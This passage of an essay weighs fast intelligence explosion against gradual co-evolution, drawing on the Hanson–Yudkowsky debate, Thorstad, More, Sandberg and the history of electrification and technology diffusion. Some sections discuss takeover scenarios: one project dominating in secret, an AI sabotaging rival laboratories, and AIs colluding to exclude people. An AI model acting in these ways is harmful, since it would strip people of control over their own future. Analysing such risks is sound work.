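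Besides rivals, governments and the public might respond, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think they would do so too slowly. Technology would speed up more than human decision-making, which the researchers at Forethought call asymmetric acceleration. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

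A more plausible form of the static-world assumption is that institutions change, but much more slowly than AI does. That would be enough for AI to outpace them.

### A static world cuts both ways

A world that stands still can't stop the leading AI because it produces no rival systems, better defences or new laws. But it also produces no new chips, power stations or laboratories, so the AI has to rely on existing ones.

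In the version of the model with *r* = 2 and *a* = 0.4, a thousandfold improvement in software takes about 14 years if the stock of computers is fixed, but about four and a half years if the stock doubles every year. The difference comes entirely from chipmakers, power companies and builders who carry on working, so in this example co-evolution makes the take-off faster.

It would also make the take-off harder for one developer to control, since chipmakers can sell to its rivals as well. People who expect a hard take-off with a single winner sometimes seem to assume that society would help the take-off but do nothing to resist it. That is possible, since a government might, for instance, buy up new chips for one favoured laboratory, but it is an extra assumption that needs its own defence.

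Yudkowsky avoids the problem by arguing that the existing stock is large enough. His AI uses computers it can rent or steal and laboratories that already take orders online. He openly treats the world as static to simplify the question, proposing to ask first how fast an AI could improve if it faced no obstacles "not already present in today's world", and to deal with monitoring and politics separately. Davidson and Houlden make similar simplifications. They freeze compute, which slows the explosion they describe, and assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks, which speeds it up.

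This defence is stronger the more data centres the world has built before take-off, because an AI could then do more without further construction. Years of gradual change could therefore make it easier for AI to take off suddenly in a changing world.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve explosively. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would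 face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

The best reply is that a loop can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In the model with *r* = 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last, but progress still speeds up because the AI doing the research has become twice as productive.

Thorstad's own figures for chips show how this can happen. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research rose eighteenfold over the same period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. This didn't lead to an explosion because better chips didn't automatically give chip companies more engineers. If each doubling had also doubled their research workforce, progress would have accelerated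 sharply. With an *r* of 5, it would have accelerated for any *a* above 0.2.

AI software may not behave like chips, and returns in drug research have fallen much faster. But the chip figures show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out a sudden transition.

Thorstad's criticism of philosophers' arguments for an explosion is more convincing. In Bostrom's 2014 model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom got this result by assuming that an AI becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence. He supported the assumption by supposing that a constant research effort had produced the past doublings in computing, when the effort had grown enormously. David Chalmers relied on a single example, the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. This example comes from the very beginning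 of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas.

Thorstad concludes that the defenders of an explosion have not met their burden of proof. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper but "undersupported" in the version later published in *Philosophical Studies*, which fits the evidence better.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup of the nine-tenths makes the whole process about 5.3 times as fast, and a thousandfold speedup makes it about 9.9 times as fast. If research has such a limit, each doubling would eventually take 41% longer than the last, even with *r* = 2.

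The simple model has no such limit, because *A*^*a* rises without limit as *A* rises. Davidson and Houlden also leave the limit out, assuming that extra thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better ones. They acknowledge that this assumption is important. It is probably true over some range, since a good researcher learns more from ten experiments than a poor one does. Nobody knows whether it still holds with a million times as many researchers and no more computers.

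Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Some of the gains also came from better software. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power.

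### Whether copies add up

A similar dispute concerns the value of copied researchers. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by Davidson and a co-author to Thorstad and other sceptics, presents a model in which, by default, doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. One reader objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that a company staffed entirely by them would be prone to groupthink. The reply was that a laboratory would assign the copies different problems. A thousand copies of its best engineer might well do more than a thousand new recruits, who would get less able as it hired more of them.

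Both points are partly right. Copies can divide up a list of experiments easily, but they are less useful when a field needs someone who thinks differently. In the simple model, either effect changes *a*, and neither side has enough evidence to say by how much.

Davidson and his co-author also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The distinction is a useful reply to Thorstad, who sets a very high bar by requiring growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An AI that improved tenfold in a few months and then stopped would not meet that bar, but it could still give its owner a dangerous advantage.

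### What the model leaves out

The model reduces AI to one number, *A*, which measures the ability to do AI research. An AI that becomes a thousand times better at AI research may not become a thousand times better at medicine, war or persuasion. The model also holds *r* and *a* constant, but a new method could raise the returns to research, or the current approach could stop yielding good ideas soon after AI takes over the work. Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption of smooth trends leads them to underestimate the chance of both extremes.

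The model also leaves out the time it takes to train a large AI system, which is weeks or months. No round can be quicker than that unless developers use some of their gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden found that allowing for retraining did not change their broad conclusion. Their model also starts at the point when AI can do all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of it, or insist on checking the results, they become the bottleneck that Thorstad describes.

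Finally, the model leaves out owners, customers and governments. A company might use its chips to serve paying users instead of running more AI researchers. It might slow down because its staff no longer understand the systems they are building, or because a court or regulator orders it to. Thieves might copy its software, which would speed up the technology but end the company's lead. None of this follows from *r* or *a*, and some of it could matter more than either.

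## The case for gradual co-evolution

People who expect gradual co-evolution think the customers, rivals and courts missing from such models will largely determine how fast the world changes. They make three separate claims: the world outside the laboratory takes time to change, no AI project will be far ahead of everyone else, and intelligence comes from groups more than from single minds.

### The world is slow

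Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of modern transhumanism, looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. But in 1998 he wrote one of the clearest replies to Vinge, questioning two assumptions.

More doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. He was sure that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that engineers could then speed it up. But speed alone might not add ability. Vinge himself had noted that a dog that thought very fast still couldn't play chess. More thought a sped-up human mind would have no more imagination than before, and would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. He argued that a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that even millions working together would bring some impressively swift improvements but no radical break. Cognitive scientists already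 have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they haven't used it to reach a higher level. One AI might think faster than one person, but many people can make up for that by dividing the work.

That last point is weak, because much research has to happen in order. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, even though the total working time is the same. Yudkowsky drew this comparison in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast). The comparison with cognitive scientists is also weak, because they can't copy or rewrite their own brains, while developers can do both with AI. More's doubt that faster thinking would be enough without better ideas about intelligence has held up better, and Thorstad's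 criticism of the growth assumptions is a more developed version of it.

The other assumption was that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of superintelligence appearing. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would not be sudden. To change the world drastically, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would speed up the whole economy a little, but mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

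More wrote that the pace would depend strongly on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed everyone else, and he made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics. The condition about numbers now weakens his case, because a developer can run many copies of a model as soon as training ends.

The idea that a superintelligence would speed up the economy only a little also has a problem. In an invented example, superintelligent firms start at 1% of the world economy and double their output every year, while everything else grows at 3% a year. In the first year the world economy grows by about 4%, which looks like a slight acceleration. After seven years these firms produce just over half of all output, and the world economy is growing by more than 50% a year. The rest of the economy keeps the average down at first, but it doesn't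 slow the fast firms. More's view holds beyond the first few years only if those firms depend on the rest of the economy for things they can't do without, such as power stations, permits or customers.

Many harmful uses of AI, such as making a biological weapon, don't require permission or a market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other problems that could arrive early, including drone swarms, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and disputes over the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. The researchers don't expect many of these to go well by default. A society that changes slowly could therefore delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers, depending on how well defences keep up.

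### From a forecast to an aim

In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (June 2025), More still expected a surge, but he explained more fully what would slow AI down. Countries have different regulations, people distrust new technology, and companies often reward their staff for behaviour that makes new tools useless. A shared customer database, for example, works only if salespeople trust one another enough to give up their leads.

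His August essay, *The Non-Singular Singularity*, separates accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, much as Yudkowsky had in 2007. It then asks whether people can keep the accelerating change while avoiding the other two. In 1998 More expected economies and institutions to slow the transition without anyone intending it, but by 2025 he was also asking how people could keep it gradual.

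The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went much further in July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. Its proposal suggests that it doesn't expect ordinary economic friction to provide enough time.

A reader of More's August essay instead doubted that change was accelerating at all. American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year), but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year). A reply, apparently More's, agreed that the trend did little to support a smooth exponential. It noted that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, but that there had been no sign of one so far. Slow growth before 2020 is therefore decent evidence against Kurzweil's kind of Singularity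 but very poor evidence against Yudkowsky's, because he expected the economy to look normal until the end.

### AI does not arrive in a vacuum

Sandberg (also writing in 1998) argued that if technology builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads, the differences between groups will grow, and one small group might come to dominate everyone else. If knowledge spreads quickly enough, the other groups will stay close behind the leader.

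The gap between the leader and everyone else depends on how long the leader's technology takes to double in ability and how long others take to copy each advance. If doubling takes *D* months and copying takes *L* months, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the followers. With a doubling time of two years and a copying delay of one year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI cuts the doubling time to three months and copying still takes a year, the leader is 16 times as capable. If copying also takes three months, it is twice as capable. Sandberg noted that technologies that increase intelligence could speed up both growth and copying, so it wasn't obvious whether they would widen or narrow the gap between people.

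He then asked what it would take for a technology to give its first owner practically unlimited power, and set four conditions for such a "dominant technology":

- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing something similar.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use the technology for domination, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

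Nuclear weapons failed this test. The United States had them first but could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably fail it too, because there would be plenty of research, competing groups and early prototypes before either appeared.

He was right about the competing groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes many developers in many countries building AI very fast, with commercial and geopolitical rivalry outweighing concern for human survival. But this also shows a weakness in using rivals as evidence for a gradual transition, because the competition that makes it harder for one developer to dominate also makes everyone hurry.

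A sufficiently capable AI might also help its owner meet the conditions on detection and prevention by finding a hidden laboratory and sabotaging its computers, which a nuclear weapon can't do. Sandberg's argument works best if the first very capable system is only slightly ahead of the next.

### UberTool and the lone project

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can all be used to improve one another. It plans to keep its best improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and repeat this until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, such bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy at most three times in history.

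Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was about as good a start as UberTool could have, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

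Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools helped his staff but didn't improve their brains, while an AI could improve its own brain.

Hanson was not persuaded by growth models built on this kind of loop. He wrote that a real economy usually has dozens of factors "coevolving", each speeding up some of the others, and that the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. A modeller who picks two factors and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily get growth to infinity.

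Both men thought much depended on whether AI improves mainly through *architecture*, the basic design of a mind, or *content*, the many smaller things it has learned. Developers can share and trade content, so the whole industry moves forward together if content matters most. If progress comes from a few deep insights into architecture, one team could find them and get far ahead of the others. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would improve it about a millionfold. He thought this was far too little, because an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to ruling the world.

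Yudkowsky disputed the size of the task. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to improve by only two to six orders of magnitude, or about seven to twenty doublings, to develop nanotechnology. Hanson's twenty insights would then be enough. The two estimates differ so much partly because Hanson counts the whole rise from insignificance, while Yudkowsky counts only the part after the critical point.

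### Why one project might still pull ahead

Yudkowsky thought one project could make little use of another's improvements because AIs would have difficulty trading what they had learned. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if they run the same code. Trading would be harder still between AIs with different architectures. He observed that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it.

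He also rejected the idea of an economy of specialised AIs, each good at one human job, and compared it to expecting an economy to make toasters but not dishwashers. Human abilities draw on many parts of the mind at once, so he thought an AI that could do biological research about as well as people could probably learn many other jobs too.

Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many different forms and then converge on a standard one. Companies with customers have good reasons to share, though researchers with grand visions may use incompatible designs.

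Each of them has since been right about something important. Developers now routinely download and adapt networks that others have trained, so the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought unlikely is normal. But he was right that one system would learn many jobs. Hanson had put some hope in Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, but AI gained its broad knowledge another way. He was closer when he told Yudkowsky that AI would have to inherit large parts of what people already know. Language models did so by learning from enormous amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic about neural networks in 2008, and later acknowledged that they had become general faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson.

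The evidence so far therefore favours general AI being made by several developers who learn from one another rather than by a lone project. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* still defends something close to the lone-project scenario, but acknowledges that most safety researchers consider it somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. The disagreement is partly about whether intelligence has a simple core that nobody has found yet. If it does, the similarity of today's networks is weak evidence about how far ahead its discoverer could get.

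Yudkowsky also wrote that his argument would still work if the take-off lasted two years rather than one week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret that long, which would be difficult but hardly unheard of. This exchange is more useful than the argument about weeks because it shows that the danger depends on how long others remain unaware of the AI as well as on how fast it improves.

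Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson considers a fast take-off highly unlikely to end the world. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expected AI to be a big part of the world when it came, but thought it was probably too early to work on reducing its risks. Waiting is sensible only if there will be plenty of warning before those risks arrive.

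### Intelligence is social

*Tracing the steps* quotes Hanson asking in 2011 whether a small nucleus would control all the resources or whether the whole civilisation would take part. Another group of critics thinks this choice is misleading, because a nucleus intelligent enough to take over would already be a kind of society.

Alexander Chislenko, a transhumanist writer who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, had stopped believing in a single point after which development would speed up infinitely or break off from the past. He noticed that forecasters had got excited about population, energy use, space travel and computing power in turn. Each time they chose whatever was growing fastest, often just before it slowed down, and saw all of history as leading up to it. He also argued that more computing power wouldn't be enough by itself. Engineers who could model a small insect's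 intelligence would get "a lot of very fast insects" from a million times more memory and speed.

Chislenko expected periods of increasingly fast growth in many areas, which people without technological enhancements could not keep up with. But he thought large research organisations might understand the whole system better than anyone had before. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" for much the same reason Lorrey gave, that a horizon moves with the observer. He thought most people had already reached the point where they could no longer understand where civilisation was going.

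Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a more ambitious version of this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation, including language, writing, law and bureaucracy, rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They see AI as continuing this sequence because language models learn from records of human communication.

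Their most surprising evidence comes from inside reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They report that these models improve by producing something like a conversation, in which different points of view question and correct one another, rather than simply by thinking for longer. After strengthening these conversations, the researchers concluded that the conversations accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to do this, but rewarding them only for accurate answers made the behaviour more common.

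Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They describe intelligence "growing like a city" and say that in a very real sense the explosion is already here. An agent with a difficult task can already make copies of itself, give each a different part of the problem and combine the results. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from a book by Agüera y Arcas, similarly questions the usual history of AI, in which a long period below human level is followed by a brief moment of equality and then a mysterious period of superintelligence.

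### Whether this makes the change less sudden

Hanson had used the same comparison in 2010. Nobody fully understands why New York works so well, and no planner could suddenly design a vastly better city, because a city's parts depend on one another in too many ways. He thought minds were similar and would improve best in small steps.

Comparing AI agents to a city gives us a good reason to expect many minds instead of one, but only a weak reason to expect slow change. Real cities grow slowly partly because people have to be born there or move there, and builders have to house them. AI agents can copy themselves in far less time, so a "city" of agents can grow as fast as someone can find computers to run it. If the computers are already there, it could become a thousand times larger in a day.

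The experiment with reasoning models has a similar limit. It suggests that disagreement helps AI to reason, at least in models that have learned from human conversation. But the disagreement takes place inside one model, on one company's computers, perhaps within minutes. So even if intelligence is social, power could still be very concentrated. A company could own an entire society of AIs and keep everything it learned. From the outside, this would look much like the single project that Yudkowsky feared.

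Evans and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that one mind will leap far ahead of all others, but a sudden change could still come from a growing number of agents or a better way of organising them. They could reply that organisations need tested rules and trust, which take time to develop. Agents that can test thousands of arrangements in a simulation may need much less time than human organisations do, although real customers and courts would still have to accept the result.

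A discussion under an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly reaches a similar conclusion. An exponential curve has no special point, because it grows by the same factor over every period of the same length. Someone who says the steep part has just begun is usually describing their own position on the curve. One reader accepted this but said the Singularity had always been about whether new ways of coordinating would emerge and reorganise everything below them, rather than about the rate of change. The person who replied, apparently Kelly, agreed that the older idea was about a change of phase and that people had since confused it with an intelligence explosion. A phase change can happen on a smooth curve, as when steadily cooling water begins to freeze.

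### If AI supplies the other parties

More argued that a superintelligence would have to wait for its partners, and Hanson argued that inventors need a large community. Sandberg added that a small group can't get far ahead in everything, because it doesn't have specialists in every necessary field. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. All these limits are much weaker if AI can supply the partners, the community and the specialists.

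Suppose a company has a million AI workers. Some of them design tools, others use the tools and report faults, and others run competing teams that try to do better. Hanson's thousands of small insights could accumulate inside that one company. The group would still be large, as Sandberg thought it must be, but it would no longer have to include many people. Evans and colleagues also want AIs to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring system. That might be a good safeguard, but it would remove one of the slower human steps. People would stay involved only if someone designed the institutions to keep them involved, as Evans and colleagues intend.

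Even with AI workers, concrete would still take time to set, and a trial meant to measure effects after a year would still take a year. Governments could refuse permission, and owners of land, mines and power stations could refuse to sell. The case for gradual change therefore has to rely more on physical delays and deliberate decisions, and less on the need for human cooperation.

Even a shared transition might be very fast. Hanson thought historical trends suggested watching for a transition, lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. If the world economy now doubles every sixteen years, a figure Yudkowsky used in the debate, it would then double every two months or every six days. Hanson was arguing against a single project taking over within weeks, but he wasn't predicting that most people could comfortably keep up.

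Rivalry between AIs might not protect people either. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that humans would keep pace with AIs. He compared people in such an economy to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would have little reason to spend what felt like a year explaining something to a person and then get a slow, probably wrong answer. If they didn't care about people, they might agree among themselves to exclude people.

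Hanson replied that this would be far from easy. AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and an attack on human owners would threaten those same institutions. This is a serious argument, but it depends on AIs being unable to separate their rights from ours, and human societies have often protected some groups' property while taking that of others.

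People might also lose control without any attack. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, considers a slow take-off in which people contribute almost nothing to the economy but live well because they own the capital. Beren thinks this is possible but doubts it would happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 discussion, doubted then that AI would come to dominate every area in which people had been superior. He noted that very intelligent beings may not want power, giving the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. By December 2024, Nielsen (2024) considered the co-evolution of civilisation with science and technology the central problem of the century. He worried about how people could get the benefits while keeping civilisation safe, which is a problem even if change is gradual.

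## How past technologies were absorbed, and how AI compares

People who expect gradual co-evolution often argue that AI will take decades to change the world, however capable it becomes, because societies took decades to absorb electricity and computers. Most technologies did spread slowly, but economists disagree about why, and some of their explanations apply to AI much better than others.

### Electricity in the factory

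Electric motors began driving factory machinery in the early 1880s. By 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Devine (1983) thought this 45-year transition was perhaps the most rapid and complete of all changes in energy use.

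The largest gains in productivity also came late. For about thirty years, American manufacturers' output grew less than 1% a year faster than their inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who bought electric motors often used them only to turn sections of the old shaft. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would knock down a working factory to get these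 advantages, so most of the gains came only when firms built new factories in the 1920s.

Cheaper electricity also helped. Its price fell sharply after about 1914, partly because individual towns no longer regulated utilities, which could then build regional networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour expensive, which gave employers a reason to reorganise. British factories adopted electricity too, but the annual growth rate of their workers' productivity rose by less than two percentage points. David and Wright suspect that differences in schooling and labour relations were part of the reason. This is good evidence for co-evolution, since the same technology had very different effects in two countries.

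In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) dispute the explanation for the delay. They point out that early power companies couldn't send electricity cheaply over long distances, so a factory near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap power decades before most others. They found that the productivity gap between industries that needed a lot of power and industries that needed little grew faster in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant. Nearby plants had raised the relative productivity of power-intensive industries by about 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries had also changed their equipment and the mix of workers they employed.

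When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationwide without accounting for location, the gains didn't appear until 1930. They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, and that reorganising factories was easier than historians had thought. They give the example of a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which went electric in 1894 because the river bank was too steep for ordinary water power. The mill needed and got motors at least six times as powerful as any General Electric had built before.

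Both explanations are probably partly right. An 11% difference between two kinds of industry is small beside the 76% rise in output per unit of input across American manufacturing in the 1920s. These figures measure different things, but they are compatible with a quick, modest gain from cheap power, followed by a larger one from new factories. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025), which follows individual manufacturers in North Carolina, also supports both explanations. Manufacturers that electrified became more productive than those that didn't, and the delays in adoption suggest that many were waiting for complementary inventions.

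If factories electrified slowly mostly because they lacked cheap power, AI should spread much faster than electricity did, because any office with an internet connection is already in the position of a factory beside a hydroelectric plant. If the delay came mostly from owners keeping old buildings and habits, a good connection won't help nearly as much.

### Local bursts and smooth averages

The electrification figures also show that a technology can spread slowly across a country but quickly in each place. A business has little reason to adopt a technology until it is good and cheap enough to pay for itself. After that, the business may get most of the benefit within a few years. Printers, for example, had mostly switched to electric power by 1900, while textile mills were generally much slower.

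These bursts don't show up in national statistics if they happen at different times. Suppose an economy has 100 industries of equal size, and each doubles its productivity over two years once a technology passes its threshold. If the industries start one after another over 40 years, national productivity grows by an average of about 1.7% a year, an unremarkable rate. If they all start within five years, it grows by about 10% a year, faster than any large rich economy has sustained. A worker in any one industry has two years to adjust in both cases, but has far fewer unaffected industries to move to in the second.

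Whether AI's effects look gradual therefore depends on how far apart in time industries reach their thresholds. With electricity, they reached them at different times because power lines spread gradually. With AI, the timing depends more on how difficult each job is and how serious a mistake would be. A model that is right 95% of the time is good enough to draft advertisements but not to land a plane. Still, a new general-purpose model may be better at law, accounting and programming at once, which could push many industries past their thresholds in the same year.

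### Computers in the office

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) argued that American productivity was growing slowly while microelectronics and communications improved fast because businesses were still early in a long reorganisation, as factories had been around 1900. The figures fit this explanation reasonably well. Computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990.

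David and Wright add that the kind of computer businesses chose may have delayed the benefits. In the 1980s, personal computers replaced machines built for one task, such as word processing. They were more flexible, but companies mostly used them to improve work that one person was already doing. Documents looked better and managers got more reports, but departments worked in much the same way. Companies started with what was easiest to organise. The next step was harder, as More found with salespeople who wouldn't share their leads.

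AI entered many offices the same way, as an assistant that one worker uses to write an email or summarise a document. If computers are a guide, the gains will be real but limited until companies redesign whole processes around AI. However, David and Wright caution against using electricity to predict the exact path of computers, because the pace depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make, and the same caution applies to predictions about AI.

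### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and historians chose them because they were interesting. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. For each technology and country, they estimated the adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country, from the shape of its later usage curve. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010). Lags had been getting shorter for two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years after another had a lag 4.3 years shorter.

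Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, have since extended this work to 31 technologies, with an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
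| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues' equation for the whole period gives a lag of about eight years for a typical technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their equation for inventions since 1990 gives a lag of about a year and a half. But the second equation is based entirely on three generations of mobile networks, and the data for those networks measure how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it.

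The trend also exaggerates how much faster technologies now spread. The data end in 2023, so the longest lag they can include for a technology invented in 2009 is 14 years, and countries that adopt it later aren't in the average yet. The result also depends on which date we count as the invention. Solar cells look slow because the count starts with a laboratory device in 1954, long before they were cheap. AI would look slow too if we dated it from the first neural networks in the 1950s.

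The adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive, not how much people use it afterwards. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. AI reached most of the world almost at once because anyone with a phone and a connection could try it, but the gap in how intensively people and firms use it could last much longer.

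### How often progress jumps

All these figures measure how technologies spread. The gradualist argument also holds that the technologies themselves improve step by step. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tested this by looking for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected examples that they or others thought might be discontinuous, found a performance measure for each, and compared every new record with the earlier trend. They expressed the size of each jump as the number of years of progress it represented at the earlier rate.

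The researchers examined 38 trends, and 20 of them had at least one jump of more than ten years. In 12, at least one jump was worth more than a century and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events caused these large, clear jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
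- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a new type of superconductor

About a third of the trends therefore had a large, clear jump. But the researchers were looking for jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably much lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a list of 50 technologies to reach a rough estimate of 4 in 50, which may still be too high.

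Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. This share is more relevant to AI than how often the jumps happened, because AI is making progress much faster than most technologies did. The average trend had one such jump per thousand years, which taken alone makes a jump in AI over the next decade seem very unlikely.

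AI Impacts studied two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no jump in either equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. A jump equal to three years of progress would not have counted, even though three years were enough to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, so the finding is weaker evidence for gradualism than it seems.

Many of the ten jumps had little practical value. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Jumps were more common in single features, such as size, than in measures of overall performance or value. An AI could likewise make a large jump on one test without becoming much more useful.

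The Atlantic flight is a better model for how AI might advance suddenly. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a short distance. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes steadily got faster and flew further, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane flew the whole way and broke the record by a factor of about four. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could speed up long projects just as suddenly. An agent may work ten times as fast as a person, but if it makes a serious mistake every few hours, a company can't give it a month's work. Once it is reliable enough, the company gets the whole speed advantage at once.

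Grace notes that people could have predicted some of these jumps by watching the right trend instead of only the old record. Rockets, for example, were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes long before a rocket could cross an ocean.

### A sudden weapon without lasting dominance

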